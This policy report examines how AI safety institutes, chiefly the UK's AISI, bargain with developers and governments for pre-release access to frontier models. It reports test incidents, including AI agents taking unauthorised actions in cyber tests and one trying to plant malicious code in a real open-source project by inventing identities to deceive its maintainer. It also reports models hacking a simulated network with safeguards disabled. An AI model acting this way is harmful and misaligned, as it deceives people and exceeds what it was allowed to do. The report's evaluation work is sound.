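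American officials disagree with the companies, and perhaps with each other, about whether permission is needed. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use new models, but a White House official denied that it approved releases. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which describes the company's restoration of Mythos 5 in June as "following the US government’s approval". The official may have meant only that no formal licensing scheme exists. A tester in London or Tokyo would find an informal veto no easier to get past than a formal one, and harder to find out about.

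### Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released its next model, again in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times report, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Similar American organisations did get access.

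Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two versions have identical weights. Fable 5.1 went on general sale the same day, so AISI could have bought access as an ordinary customer and tested the same underlying model, but only after the launch and with the safeguards on. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, did take part in Anthropic's evaluations before the launch.

The reason Anthropic withheld the model is disputed. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes it to an order from the White House. This explanation fits Anthropic's announcement, in which the company limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

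Another possible reason is what happened in AISI's own testing. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 cyber test runs, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber evaluations.

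So Anthropic had its own reason to be careful with AISI that month. The government explanation is more likely, because OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with AISI, faced the same request within weeks. But nobody has published when the White House first asked. Ticong also points out that AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 although the model had been restricted to American organisations after a US government review, which leaves the change unexplained.

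Because of this uncertainty, AISI would have risked blaming Anthropic for a White House decision if it had publicised the refusal. The Cabinet Office responded cautiously, telling the Financial Times that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and others.

### The September request

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers both the launches and the request. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg the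 day after it ran.

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, also reports this motive. The second was that the United States was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

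The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them in American power stations and government networks, so it makes sense to fix those flaws before more copies are in use. But AISI works for a close ally, and the companies were already selling guarded versions of these models to the public when the story was reported. The remaining fear would presumably be that an unguarded model might leak from AISI, or misbehave there, as Mythos 5 had. A shorter American review or tighter security at AISI could have addressed those risks.

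The other reason is unrelated to security and would apply to any foreign tester. The claim about long-standing policy is also doubtful. Fable 5 launched in June, only a week after the executive order, and AISI worked on it before the launch, so American testers cannot have had an exclusive 30-day review under that order before AISI began. Either American testers had gone first by informal arrangement, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

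AISI's public response was as mild as the Cabinet Office's earlier that month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had lacked access to Anthropic's model.

The companies could in principle have refused. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far, and OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic had particular reason to comply, since its recent history would probably lead it to take a polite request as a warning. In June it had lost, for 19 days, a product used by hundreds of millions of people, because of a letter that gave no details. Chatham House also notes a national security directive of 5 June, which required US agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology.

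### Why Washington changed its mind

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Administration representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph story, AISI regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the September reports had named only the last two.

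Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph stories, but the interruption may have been longer. If the White House was already behind the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days had passed since AISI first went without access to a model.

The only explanation on record for the reversal is British lobbying. According to Butcher, it followed behind-the-scenes work by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. This work may well have helped, but the evidence is thin. The account comes second-hand from one newspaper, no American official has confirmed it, and the British government had good reason to want the credit. Lobbying by the prime minister's office had also failed completely in June.

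Other explanations fit the dates just as well. The request asked the companies to wait only until the US had tested the models, and those tests may have finished. The administration was also changing its approach to AI safety more generally. It had signed voluntary commitments with AI companies on 29 September, and on 9 October its new task force told developers to report security incidents. The Straits Times treats the reversal as part of this softer stance on international safety work.

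None of these accounts mentions another government asking on Britain's behalf, though Japan, Canada or the EU may have done so in private. The October reversal does not show whether allied pressure would work, since nobody appears to have tried it.

AISI's access to OpenAI's models had clearly recovered by December, when it published tests of two of them with the safeguards off. Its access to Anthropic's models is less clear. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2 to "vetted organizations" and doesn't say they must be American, but being able to apply for a released model is different from testing it before launch.

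### Whether a joint agreement would have helped

Separate agreements protected neither Britain nor the EU, but a joint agreement would not necessarily have done better. In June it would have made no difference, because an order that covers every foreign national applies whether institutes have signed one agreement together or several separately.

A developer can refuse a request, so the form of the agreement could affect whether it complies. In the earlier example, testing by either institute D or E alone is worth 10 to Halden, and testing by both is worth 12. Suppose Halden's government asks it to drop E. If the institutes have separate agreements, Halden loses testing worth 2 but no longer has to give E its share of 1, so complying leaves it worse off by 1. If they have a joint agreement under which neither will test unless both can, Halden loses the whole deal, which leaves it worse off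 by 6.

The joint agreement therefore protects E if Halden would lose more than 1 and less than 6 by defying the government. Below that range Halden would refuse the request even without the agreement, and above it Halden would comply despite the agreement. After June, an American developer could reasonably expect to lose far more by defying the government than government testing is worth to it, because an export directive can shut down its best product.

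The institutes might instead deter the government from asking. Suppose that Washington gains 4 by keeping E away from the model, has no objection to D, and loses 3 for each country it quarrels with. With separate agreements, excluding E would leave Washington with a net gain of 1. With a joint agreement, it would have to quarrel with both countries and would lose 2 overall, so it would not try to exclude E.

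But if Washington wants to keep the model from both institutes and values each denial at 4, it gains 8 and loses 6 whether they signed jointly or separately. The joint agreement therefore does not deter it. It also makes the cutoff easier, because one request to one contact point now cuts off both.

The reasons the American official gave in September suggest a general policy. Wanting to go first because the companies are American is a reason to object to every foreign tester. AISI may have been the only institute named because it alone regularly received unreleased American models. If other institutes had been getting them through a joint agreement with AISI, the policy would probably have covered them too. A joint agreement looks more useful when a government has a grievance against one country, and the American government has not publicly given such a grievance as its reason.

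If AISI and ENISA had promised to test together or not at all, ENISA would also have had to give up a model that the EU had spent months negotiating for. Its access to Mythos 5 became public on 10 September, the day after Kelly reported that AISI had missed out on Mythos 5.1. An EU official might fairly ask why European power grids should wait for a dispute between London and Washington. Neither Halden nor its government need take such a promise seriously unless each member would really give up its access.

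Having the American institute as a member would not solve this. CAISI has its own agreements with the developers, so it could go on testing after the foreign members lost access. The US government could therefore end the joint arrangement without reducing what it knows about the models.

Allies might get further by being useful to the United States. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Trump's White House now sees alliances in terms of how partners can help America win the AI race. If that is accurate, one institute that finds flaws American testers miss may have more influence than several governments complaining together. This would also explain why Britain was the ally that got its access back, although this is a guess.

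Institutes could share information without bargaining together. By early September AISI knew that it had missed Mythos 5.1, and ENISA knew whether Anthropic had mentioned the US government during their negotiations. If institutes told each other when a developer refused or delayed access and what reason it gave, they could more easily tell whether the company or a government had made the decision. A phone call would be enough, and a developer could not easily object unless its agreements made the negotiations confidential.

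## Choosing between separate, coordinated and joint negotiation

An institute that knows what the developer's home government will tolerate still has to decide whether to approach the developer alone or with other institutes. The institutes that would gain most from partners usually have the least to offer them, so one institute's best choice may be a poor one for the others.

### Which form suits which institute

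Separate bargaining suits an institute with skills that developers cannot easily find elsewhere, and AISI is the clearest example. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to just over 50 organisations, most of which it did not name. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that AISI also got the model and published an evaluation that month, while most governments had no access. AISI needed no partners to get access, and waiting for other institutes to agree terms would have slowed it down.

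A small institute can be in the same position if it is the only one that does a particular test. Suppose only B can check whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons hold in Korean and Arabic. No other institute can replace B, and under the bargaining model such institutes do better negotiating separately. But this gives B leverage only if Halden cares about the result.

The European Commission should usually negotiate alone as well. It cannot share its legal powers with Canada or Japan, and a developer would be more wary of a group that included a regulator. France's institute might gain from a joint voluntary agreement, but a contract with a developer could count against it if it later wanted to test models for the Commission.

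Coordinated bargaining suits institutes that can each get some kind of agreement but are unsure what to ask for. It takes little work, since a few officials can draft a list of minimum terms, and each institute keeps the right to sign alone. A common minimum could improve Japan's memorandum with Anthropic at renewal, since its published summary does not mention access to models. Coordination is also the easiest form of bargaining to defend in Washington, because the US government can hardly object to allies comparing contracts, and CAISI could adopt the same terms itself. But a common minimum does not help an institute like C, which the developer refuses to deal with at all.

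Joint bargaining suits institutes that do similar tests, because the developer could otherwise use one in place of another. It also helps if the institutes are alike in other ways, such as their access to classified material. If one institute's staff are allowed to see classified material about weapons and another's are not, the two cannot plan the same tests, and a single agreement must either leave out the sensitive work or give the first institute a better deal. Australia, Britain and Canada, which already exchange intelligence with New Zealand and the United States through the Five Eyes alliance, could probably manage a joint agreement on cyber testing more easily than the whole Network could.

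The members of a joint agreement should also be about equally exposed to American pressure. A government in the middle of a trade negotiation with Washington may withdraw its institute as soon as Washington asks, and the other members would then have spent months on an agreement that no longer holds.

Delegated access suits an institute like C, which has only a handful of staff. C could spend most of a year negotiating for a model that it lacks the people to test. It would learn more by sending two of its staff to work in A's team, if Halden and its government allow that. A may welcome them if they bring a language or speciality that its team lacks. The arrangement suits C less well once it has its own laboratory and questions, because A will put its own tests first.

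### The British and American agreement of 2024

The best example of partial pooling is the memorandum that Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a more detailed basis for the cooperation the two countries had promised when they announced their institutes. Donelan's statement to Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), lists a shared approach to evaluating models first among the joint activities. The AI Security Institute's notice also includes sharing access to models. The governments also planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model, which would not require a developer's permission.

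The pooling was partial because each institute kept negotiating with developers for itself. Neither publicly promised to turn down access to a model if the other could not get it.

The two institutes used the memorandum within three months. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it announced that the British institute had tested the model before the launch and shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum. The American institute did not sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August. The United States therefore benefited from the more limited kind of delegated access, in which the lead institute shares results.

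By November the two institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) counted the test among the first real signs of collaboration between institutes, but asked whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper that collaboration.

It is hard to tell how much access the memorandum produced, because Anthropic might have agreed to the tests without it. The memorandum also did not stop the White House from asking developers in September 2026 to keep new models from AISI. An agreement between two institutes can settle how they use the access they have, but it gives them little protection if one of their governments decides to delay the other institute's access.

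### Whether middle powers have leverage

Most of the published debate concerns "middle powers", a loose term for countries other than the United States and China that have some economic and diplomatic weight. Much of it is about commercial access (the right to buy and use the best models), which authors do not always distinguish from access for testing.

A June 2026 Chatham House article contrasts two strategies. A country can align with one superpower, for example by offering data, energy or preferential treatment to the superpower's AI companies, or it can coordinate with other middle powers. The article favours coordination because alignment does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It argues that countries negotiating as a bloc could appeal to two interests they share with the companies. Developers want their government customers abroad to trust them, and neither side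 wants disruption to systems that everyone uses. The article describes the Network as a platform for coordination, although its founders did not design it for political action.

Events soon supported only half of this argument. Nine days after the article came out, the US export directive cut off Britain, a close ally, along with everyone else. But a bloc with plenty of leverage over Anthropic would still have had none over the Commerce Department. The article is also mainly about using models to defend computer networks and does not discuss how institutes could negotiate access for testing.

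In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help advance cooperation that other middle powers increasingly see as necessary. British ministers had been moving in that direction since April, when Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Kendall also told reporters that other countries had shown interest in AISI's evaluation of Mythos. This suggests that an institute that obtains good access alone can become a more attractive partner, although it also needs partners less.

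Some of Chatham House's advice favours bargaining as a bloc. In a separate set of recommendations, however, it advises countries to negotiate their own partnerships with leading AI companies, offering specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term commercial access to models or computing power.

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht is much more sceptical. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers cannot substantially influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. A developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can call on the US government for help. He also objects to a proposal for middle powers to coerce the United States together, arguing that each member would have a strong incentive to defect.

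Leicht's argument concerns attempts to change how AI is developed, and an institute that asks for three weeks with a nearly finished model is asking for much less. Halden can agree without changing how it trains anything, at least until the institute finds something alarming. So the argument does not show that institutes lack leverage over testing. But Leicht also observes that foreign rules on technology work best when mid-level officials settle them quietly, and that AI now attracts too much political attention for this. Institutes negotiating publicly as a group would draw that attention, whereas AISI's arrangements with individual companies went on for years without much of it.

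Leicht still thinks that middle powers should bargain. *Import Imperatives* favours "leverage-based plays" to secure imports of AI. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggests that a country able to build a large data centre in one or two years could ask an AI company for equal access in return. The research organisation Forethought also wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. These proposals all concern commercial access, so a country could secure everything they ask for and its government might still not see new models before its citizens do.

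Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that leverage depends on how fast the best models are improving and how far they are ahead of cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, they expect the United States to restrict access, and they advise countries to find a part of the AI supply chain that American companies cannot do without. They consider such a position useful in almost every future. They too are writing about general access to models, but the size of the gap also matters to testers. If open models were nearly as good as Halden's, an institute could study similar dangers without Halden's cooperation.

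Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also favours collective bargaining power, but mainly through public purchasing, and warns against using the supply chain as a weapon. Europe, Japan and South Korea make equipment and memory chips that American AI depends on, but Brookings thinks that presenting these as leverage would invite the confrontation the countries want to avoid. It expects some American reaction, such as new conditions on chip exports, even to a carefully framed effort.

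The same report describes a draft State Department letter stating that membership in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. A group of institutes seeking three weeks of access to a model does not obviously conflict with a supply-chain initiative, but officials in Tokyo or Seoul might not want to risk the US deciding that it does.

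Institutes do not control any of these assets. A government that used its chip industry as leverage would probably seek models for its hospitals and banks before it sought access for testers. The institute's best chance may be to add a clause to a deal its government is already negotiating. If South Korea were securing a supply of Halden's models in return for memory chips, early access for its institute would add little to Halden's costs. The institute would then get access it could not have won by itself or, probably, with other institutes. But it could lose that access in a trade dispute unrelated to testing.

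### What a developer gains from one counterpart

Developers have complained about foreign testing before. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given Britain's institute its models before release, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, a Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should only have to comply with American regulations, and sources at other companies worried about leaked secrets and delayed launches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

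Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported similar impatience. According to China Daily's account of that story, people close to the companies urged the institute to work faster and noted that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a release because of its findings. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed in November 2023 to let governments test models before release. No text of that commitment is public, so it is unclear exactly what they agreed to.

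A single counterpart would deal with some of these objections. If Halden's engineers need ten working days to prepare a secure test environment for one institute, three separate environments would take 30, while one shared environment might take 15. Halden would also have fewer places where leaks could occur and only one date to plan the launch around.

Meta's objection, by contrast, is about whose rules apply. A joint agreement with Britain, Canada and Japan would not satisfy a company that wants to deal only with its own government. If such a company agreed to deal with a single institute at all, it would presumably choose the American one, which could then share its results abroad.

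When Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, became a partner of the US institute, it proposed that developers could test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. This would save governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. Scale has a commercial interest in the proposal, since it would run the tests. Developers would also decide whether to share the results, so an institute abroad might see only the reassuring ones.

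Scale's proposal allows the institutes to bargain separately. Three institutes can each hold their own agreement with Halden and still run one set of tests in one environment, and most of Halden's savings come from the shared environment. The institutes could therefore offer to share an environment and a list of questions if Halden gives each of them a longer window, while keeping their separate agreements.

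A joint agreement also carries a risk for Halden, because one refusal could lose it every tester at once. Developers who dislike dealing with many governments may therefore dislike dealing with a united group of them even more. Dealing with many governments has proved bearable so far. Anthropic, which found the idea difficult in 2024, has since signed with the American, British, Japanese and Australian governments.

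### Evidence from medicines

Governments have more experience of joint bargaining over medicines. Belgium and the Netherlands began to cooperate on drug prices in 2015, and Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland later joined them in a group called BeNeLuxA. Members that want a particular drug form a group to negotiate for it, and the others do not have to take part.

Joint negotiations over drug prices have had mixed results. In 2017 Belgium and the Netherlands together failed to agree a price with Vertex for the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi. The Netherlands then negotiated alone and reached a deal that autumn. In 2018 the same two countries jointly agreed terms with Biogen for Spinraza, which treats spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In 2021 the two countries and Ireland jointly agreed terms with Novartis for Zolgensma, a gene therapy for the same disease. The prices are confidential,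 so outsiders cannot tell whether the countries paid less together than they would have alone.

The EU's joint purchase of Covid-19 vaccines was much larger. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the European Commission had signed contracts worth €71 billion, for up to 4.6 billion doses, by November 2021. The auditors found that the scheme had secured a range of vaccines from different companies, but the EU had started buying later than Britain and the United States. Most of the 2020 contracts had no specific terms on supply disruptions, and the Commission had limited leverage over the manufacturers when deliveries fell short in early 2021. It negotiated better terms in later contracts.

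The audit also found that the Commission's president handled preliminary talks with Pfizer in March 2021 without the joint team that member states had set up to negotiate on their behalf. The Commission gave the auditors no information about those talks. Countries that appoint a common negotiator may find it hard to learn what the negotiator discussed.

The comparison with drug purchasing fails in an important respect, because institutes don't buy anything. Countries that buy a drug together offer the company more sales, which it loses if it refuses them. Institutes that test together offer a developer more findings, though many may overlap, and the developer can still sell its model in their countries if it refuses. A drug company can also make another million doses fairly cheaply once the factory is running, whereas Halden's engineers have a fixed number of weeks before the launch.

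Governments also face less pressure at home to settle over model access than over drugs. Patients campaign for a drug, but few voters would notice that an institute had missed a test. An institute could therefore hold out more easily than a health ministry can, but it has less time to negotiate. Drug negotiations can take many months, and Halden launches in six weeks.

The flexible membership of BeNeLuxA may still be worth copying. Two or three institutes could negotiate jointly over one model and separately over the next, without asking all ten members of the Network to agree. They would need to settle most of the terms in advance, because the EU's late start shows how slowly a large group can move even in an emergency.

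### Hold-outs, side deals and free riding

A hold-out is a member that refuses to join an agreement until the others offer it more. In the earlier example, A gets three weeks by negotiating alone, B gets one and C gets none, while a joint agreement gives them two weeks each. A could refuse to sign for less than three. B and C could then split the remaining three weeks. One and a half weeks each is still more than either would get alone, so they have good reason to give in.

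C cannot do the same. If C blocks the agreement, A goes back to three weeks and C to nothing, so the others need not take C's threat seriously. Holding out mostly helps the member with the best fallback, so a joint agreement meant to help C may end up helping A.

The group could reduce this problem by letting the agreement go ahead with any two members. But that makes it easier for Halden to offer one member a side deal, meaning a better separate agreement in return for leaving the group. Suppose Halden offers A four weeks, and B and C then fall back to what they could get alone:

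| | A | B | C | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agreements | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint agreement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Side deal with A | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

A gets twice as much as under the joint agreement, and Halden has to support five weeks of testing instead of six. A also does better than if nobody had proposed a joint agreement. A may therefore support the group only until it gets an offer from Halden.

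Governments can make side deals too. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, considers a coalition that would use its members' chip and energy industries to win access to American AI, and warns that the United States could break it up by making separate deals with its members. That argument is about commercial access, but Washington could divide institutes in the same way by exempting one country from a restriction. Britain asked for such an exemption in June 2026. If Britain had been in a joint agreement with the EU and Japan then, winning the exemption would probably have ended the agreement.

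A developer may be able to resist a joint front without tempting any member away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American non-profits. METR took part in evaluating Mythos 5.1 while AISI waited. Even if every government institute joined the front, Halden could still turn to private testers, although they lack access to classified information about weapons.

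Institutes could make side deals harder by showing one another their agreements. Each agreement could also require Halden to extend to that institute any better terms it gives another. Halden would then refuse A a fourth week, because B could claim the same. But A would expect this and might not agree to the clause. The group could stop sharing results with a member that left, but that threat is weakest against A, which produces most of the results.

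Countries can free ride on each other's testing. If A finds a flaw and Halden repairs it, people in every country are safer, including those whose governments paid for no testing. Suppose a test costs 3 and is worth 2 to each of three countries, or 6 in all. No country would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 1 and is better off by 1. If the test is instead worth 4 to A's country, A will run it even without contributions, so the other two have no reason to contribute. The economist Mancur Olson described this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where the member with the most at stake tends to pay for the common benefit and smaller members let it.

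Britain looks rather like A's country, since it spends far more on its institute than the United States does. This free riding does little harm as long as Britain keeps paying. It does more harm in a joint negotiation, because every member would benefit from a firm refusal to accept bad terms, but each would prefer that another member announce it and risk a quarrel with Halden. The group could ask every member to contribute something before it joins, such as staff, a test in its own language or a share of the computing costs. This would exclude some of the countries that most need help, unless the group accepted small contributions from them.

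### What governments have agreed

Governments signed two relevant agreements in the autumn of 2026, and Britain proposed a third. None of the three would commit its parties to negotiate access together.

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after the news that Washington had dropped its request about AISI. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes regular exchanges between the two institutes on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The two governments are also "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, but they have not promised to test models jointly. Neither government agreed to share a model with the other or to refuse a model that the other could not have.

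Information sharing under the partnership could still help the two institutes compare notes on refusals and delays. But the governments plan to send sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels where appropriate, and the United States belongs to Five Eyes, so a British official might choose another channel to discuss American pressure with a Canadian colleague.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) followed on 9 November. It lists nine governments as signatories: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. Only four of the Network's ten members signed (Britain, Canada, France and Japan).

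The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They gave the Network a possible role in making results easier to compare. These provisions all concern what happens after an institute has tested a model.

Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, which is the closest the declaration comes to providing for access. The promise applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The existing arrangements are separate agreements, so a developer could keep the promise without offering any institute anything new. Nine governments and nine companies agreed on one text, which shows that they can negotiate as a group, but they may have succeeded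 because the text required so little of the companies.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, and Britain will pursue it during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The proposal does not specify who would choose the experts, when they would see a model or what would happen if a developer refused.

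Burnham also offered to open AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. This could become a form of delegated access if AISI let foreign testers work on unreleased models or shared its results with them. Burnham did not promise either, and AISI would need the developers' consent to let foreign testers in and perhaps also to share results. Britain was still dealing with the companies one at a time and on its own behalf. Burnham raised the risks in person with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI next.

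The G20 would be a difficult place to organise joint negotiation. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any text that committed other governments to bargain jointly with American companies. It might accept a general right for independent experts to check models, particularly if each country could choose the experts.

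## Settling the terms of access

Suppose Halden has agreed in principle to let institutes A, B and C test its model. It can still take back much of that access when the two sides settle the details, for example through a low limit on questions or a veto over the final report.

Outsiders know few of the terms. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that under the American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies would share major new models before and after release, but it gives no number of days. Britain's memoranda also omit the terms of AISI's access. Most of the public evidence comes from reports on particular models, where testers and developers mention dates and test conditions in passing.

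Vague wording favours the developer, because the developer controls the model. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) points out that "sufficient" is still ambiguous.

### When the window opens and how long it lasts

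An institute wants to start testing early, while the developer still has time to act on the findings. The developer would rather have a short window just before launch, because an early version may differ a lot from the one it sells and every extra week of testing adds to the risk of a leak.

The best-documented case is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, the date on its accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

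AISI also had access to the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release, and describes its pre-release tests in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates the release to 3 September.

| Tester | Model | Known dates | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October to 13 November 2026 (19 days) | 17 November 2026 |
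| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 to 13 November 2026 (four days) | 17 November 2026 |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before release, exact dates unclear | 3 September 2026 |

AISI ran its cyber tests of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, though it may have had the model for longer. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break in, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours. An institute can run many attempts at the same time, but only two 42.6-hour attempts fit one after the other in four days, so a technical fault late in the window could leave the institute without a result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

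When testing starts late, the developer has little time to fix flaws before launch. OpenAI sent SecureBio updated versions of the model a week after the preliminary findings. AISI's cyber tests ended four days before the launch, so if they had revealed a flaw that took a week to fix, OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or release the model with the flaw.

If Halden will not give A three weeks, A may do better with a single week one month before launch than with two weeks just before launch. The access window should also start on the day A's accounts work. Otherwise, a slow setup or an overrunning US government review would use up days the agreement promised A.

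### Which version the institute tests

Halden will want to keep changing the model until launch. An institute would defeat its own purpose by forbidding this, since it tests models partly to get faults fixed. The institute needs to know what has changed and to have time to test again.

SecureBio's work shows why testers need access after they report their first findings. It first tried a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate filters that OpenAI runs around the model. The variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier models had often refused such requests without the filters. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. If SecureBio's access had ended with its preliminary findings, it could not have confirmed the fix. It is worse for the public if a developer changes a model after it passes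 a test and nobody outside the company checks whether it still passes.

SecureBio's variants all had the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the trained model, with different safeguards. If a developer changes only the filters, findings about what the model can do should still hold, but findings about how well it refuses may not. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky cyber requests after AISI's tests. AISI's results are still good evidence of the model's hacking ability, but customers can learn little from them about those safeguards.

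Further training after a model is tested can change its behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it would act against its developer's intentions. Such findings apply to the released model only if the developer has not altered the relevant behaviour since the snapshot.

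If an institute concedes this term, Halden can truthfully say that a government tested its model, even if later training has changed the model considerably since the test. A fair compromise would require Halden to identify the checkpoint tested, report any later training and allow a short retest if it makes a major change.

### Safeguards, reasoning and filters

Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester can question the model and see its answers, but gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its unedited reasoning, and may let the tester train it further on chosen data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

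The framework draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Google, which develops models itself, supported the project. The framework covers private testers but not government regulators, so it fits institutes only by analogy. It still gives them a common vocabulary and rates the risks of each kind of access separately. It treats permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault. An institute that needs access only to the model's reasoning can point out that it is asking for much less.

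This scale does not fully account for **safeguards**. A tester may have only black-box access to a version without safeguards. Losing control of that version would be more dangerous than losing control of the one on sale, and developers fear this. But an institute that tests a model with its safeguards on learns little about what a criminal could do after bypassing them.

At least two developers evidently grant AISI this term. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off their classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests), according to its *Incident Report*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, both models broke into the network in every completed run, although AISI had not planted a route for them to find. The result supported OpenAI's decision to put both models in its highest category of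 cyber risk.

The Zero Energy tests also had limits, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI warned that the results did not reflect performance with the safeguards on. An institute that wants to tell the public how safe a product is therefore also needs the version with safeguards. SecureBio had access to versions with and without them.

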